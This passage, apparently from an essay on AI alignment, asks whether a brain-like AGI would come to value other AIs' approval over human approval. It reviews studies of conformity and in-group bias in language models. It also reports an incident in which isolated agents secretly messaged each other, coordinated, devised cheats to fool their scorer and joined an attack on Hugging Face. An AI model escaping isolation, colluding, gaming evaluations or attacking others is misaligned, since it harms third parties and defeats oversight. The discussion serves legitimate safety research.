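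An AGI that didn't turn to its copies for approval might not turn to anyone. Byrnes argues both sides of whether it would still behave well. On the pessimistic side, he points out that people start behaving badly or irrationally without social contact or with unchecked power. He suspects that pride keeps someone honest only if it is occasionally backed by real approval and a real chance of getting caught. On the optimistic side, he notes that Lee Kuan Yew had plenty of power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. This is thin evidence, since Lee still lived among colleagues, rivals and voters, and didn't have total power over them. Byrnes ends up thinking that some motives would survive extreme differences in power, but only in the right kind of setup.

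### Why parents keep their influence

The human shift is partial. Parents still mattered a great deal to the older students in Welborn and colleagues' experiment and Furman and Buhrmester's survey. If an AGI changed no more than that, its creators might do tolerably well.

An AGI may lack whatever keeps parents important, though. Parents feed and house their children, share a long history with them, and generally love them and are loved in return. Byrnes thinks separate brain circuits produce love, loneliness and play, and he would leave those circuits out of an AGI because he doesn't see how they would make it safer. That could be a mistake if this kind of attachment is what brings people back to their mothers after adolescence. An AGI would depend on people for electricity and computer chips, but only until it could get them some other way.

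People could matter less to the AGI as its abilities grew. The engineers who impressed an early version might matter as little to a late one as a 4-year-old admirer did to Byrnes's son.

One commenter on Byrnes's work extends this idea with a comparison to birds. People know that birds have preferences about food, territory and mates, but don't care whether birds approve of what people do. An AGI might recognize human preferences just as clearly and find them just as irrelevant. Byrnes replied that the question can't be settled without a detailed design, because programmers could adjust settings that have no counterpart in any brain. This reply is reasonable as far as it goes, since an AGI's designers would be trying very hard to make it care what humans think, while nobody ever tried to make humans care what birds think. But it leaves the plan for doing so to be worked out later.

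The comparison with birds doesn't suggest that an AGI would turn to other AIs, because finding better friends isn't why we ignore birds. An AGI could lose interest in human approval without becoming more interested in the approval of other AIs, much as adults lost influence in the London experiment while teenagers gained hardly any influence.

Someone can care how a creature feels without caring what it thinks of him, as people do when they put out seed for birds in winter. Sympathy reward could similarly keep an AGI caring how we feel after it had stopped caring what we think of it. This is better than indifference, but approval reward was supposed to prevent it. An AGI that wanted us to be happy and didn't mind what we thought of its methods might give us heroin.

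### How present AI agents respond to one another

Nobody can test any of this on a brain-like AGI. Today's AI agents are mostly language models that carry out tasks over many steps. A language model learns first by predicting text that people wrote, so it may behave as if it wanted approval just because people do. These agents are therefore a poor guide to what an innate reward would do, but they show how AIs can affect each other.

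Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, ranging from comparisons of line lengths to logic puzzles. Before it answered, each model saw seven other participants agree on the same wrong answer. When no participant had a group label, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told the models which group they and the others belonged to.

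| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, with no meaning | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Same or different family of models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |

The models conformed more when the majority was labelled as AI assistants than when it was unlabelled. Labelling the majority as human made no significant difference. For comparison, the researchers cite a 1990 experiment on people by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, in which conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another. The models showed a similar but much weaker preference for their own group.

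This isn't much evidence of kinship among AIs. The instructions referred to "AI assistants like you", which is a fairly obvious hint. The models also resisted a meaningless colour group more than they did humans, so the label mattered even when it gave no information about the participants. Soffer and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to defer to people, or that the models took the unlabelled participants to be human.

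Conformity to unlabelled majorities fell to 6.7% when the models were asked to reason step by step. When they reasoned this way, a majority from the model's own group raised conformity to only 8.1% on average, which could be chance. If a few lines of reasoning remove most of the effect, it probably isn't a strong drive. The models also differed from people in how they reacted to dissenters. People are far less likely to conform when one ally gives the right answer. When the models answered without reasoning, an ally from their own group made almost no difference, while an ally from the other group raised conformity to their own group's mistake to 21.4%.

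*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Tajfel's experiment on favouritism with 64 agents in two arbitrary groups. Each agent chose among 13 ways of dividing points between two others, where more for one always meant less for the other. When one recipient belonged to the agent's own group and the other didn't, agents favoured their own. This favouritism disappeared when the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, but persisted when the agents were unsure whether this was true.

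These agents discriminated against other AIs more readily than against people, which is roughly the opposite of turning towards their own kind. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of treating humans well that applies only when they believe they are dealing with one. A brain-like AGI whose reward depended on recognizing people could have the same weakness. If it came to doubt that the person typing was human, it might no longer find her approval rewarding.

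The share of peers that must disagree with an agent to change its opinion varies by model. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that agents in simulated social networks kept their opinions under light pressure and then changed them abruptly. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, changed only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while a small OpenAI model gave way to a dissenting minority. Both models are now old, so the exact thresholds matter less than the difference between them. The social pull formula adds up contacts without such thresholds. If AGIs have them, a hundredfold increase in contacts might have no effect on one AGI and overwhelm another.

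AI agents can also influence one another over time. Soffer and colleagues cite research by Magistrali and Shani in which a committed minority of models steered a whole population's decision over repeated rounds. They also cite a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, which found that language models favour text written by language models. This preference could affect whom an AGI listens to. But a model may favour such text because it is clear or resembles what the model would have written itself, and the model gets no approval from reading it.

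### The agents on the message board

The most striking example comes from security tests at OpenAI in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to write to each other, and many later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, describes how the agents treated one another.

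Agents that came across the shared message board often reacted with excitement. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its private reasoning. They asked each other for help and shared what they had learned. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, which others accepted, often delegating parts of them. They developed conventions for working together, such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. Some put their own task at risk by running experiments to get information for what they called the "collective".

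This resembles teenagers forming a gang in several ways, including how fast it happened. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days, an average of nearly 60 per agent. People had set the tasks but didn't take part in this conversation, so for a while the agents' contacts were even more lopsided than in the illustrative example.

But the agents had practical reasons to cooperate. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and a general way to fool the scoring system would have helped all of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the same inquiry, reports that the agents had devised a cheat for every task within four hours, though they didn't expect it to satisfy the scorer. The apparent self-sacrifice is also less impressive than it sounds, because some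 of the agents that took these risks believed they had already spoiled their own chances.

Excitement at finding company is also easy to explain without a wish for approval. A castaway who sees smoke on the next island is excited because someone there may have a boat. A language model has also been trained on many stories about castaways, so it may write what a person would write in that position, whatever is going on inside it.

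### Testing for a wish for approval

Conforming to other agents may just mean treating their answers as evidence. Seven participants who agree are usually right. Soffer and colleagues review several studies in which models conform more when a question is hard or they are unsure. Soffer and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in which Bito and colleagues claim to find normative conformity in language models, which is going along with others to meet expectations. Even if that is right, a model could have learned the behaviour from descriptions of people who wanted to fit in.

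As a first test, researchers could adapt Deutsch and Gerard's partitions by showing an agent the same answers from the same peers, but telling it in half the trials that nobody will see its reply. Only the audience would differ between trials. A stronger test would offer the agent another AI's good opinion in exchange for doing somewhat worse on its own task, when that opinion could bring it no help or information later. An agent that wanted approval for its own sake should sometimes accept that trade. An agent that imitates people might accept it too, so neither test is conclusive for a language model.

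Researchers could record every time a brain-like AGI's approval reward fired, how strongly, and whether a person or an AI had set it off. If AIs set off a growing share of these rewards, researchers could tell from the strength of each response whether the AGI had come to value their approval more or was just meeting them more often. Nobody can tell this from a teenager's behavior, such as dyeing their hair blue. Imagined reactions would be harder to trace, because researchers would have to work out from the AGI's internal activity whom, if anyone, it had in mind.
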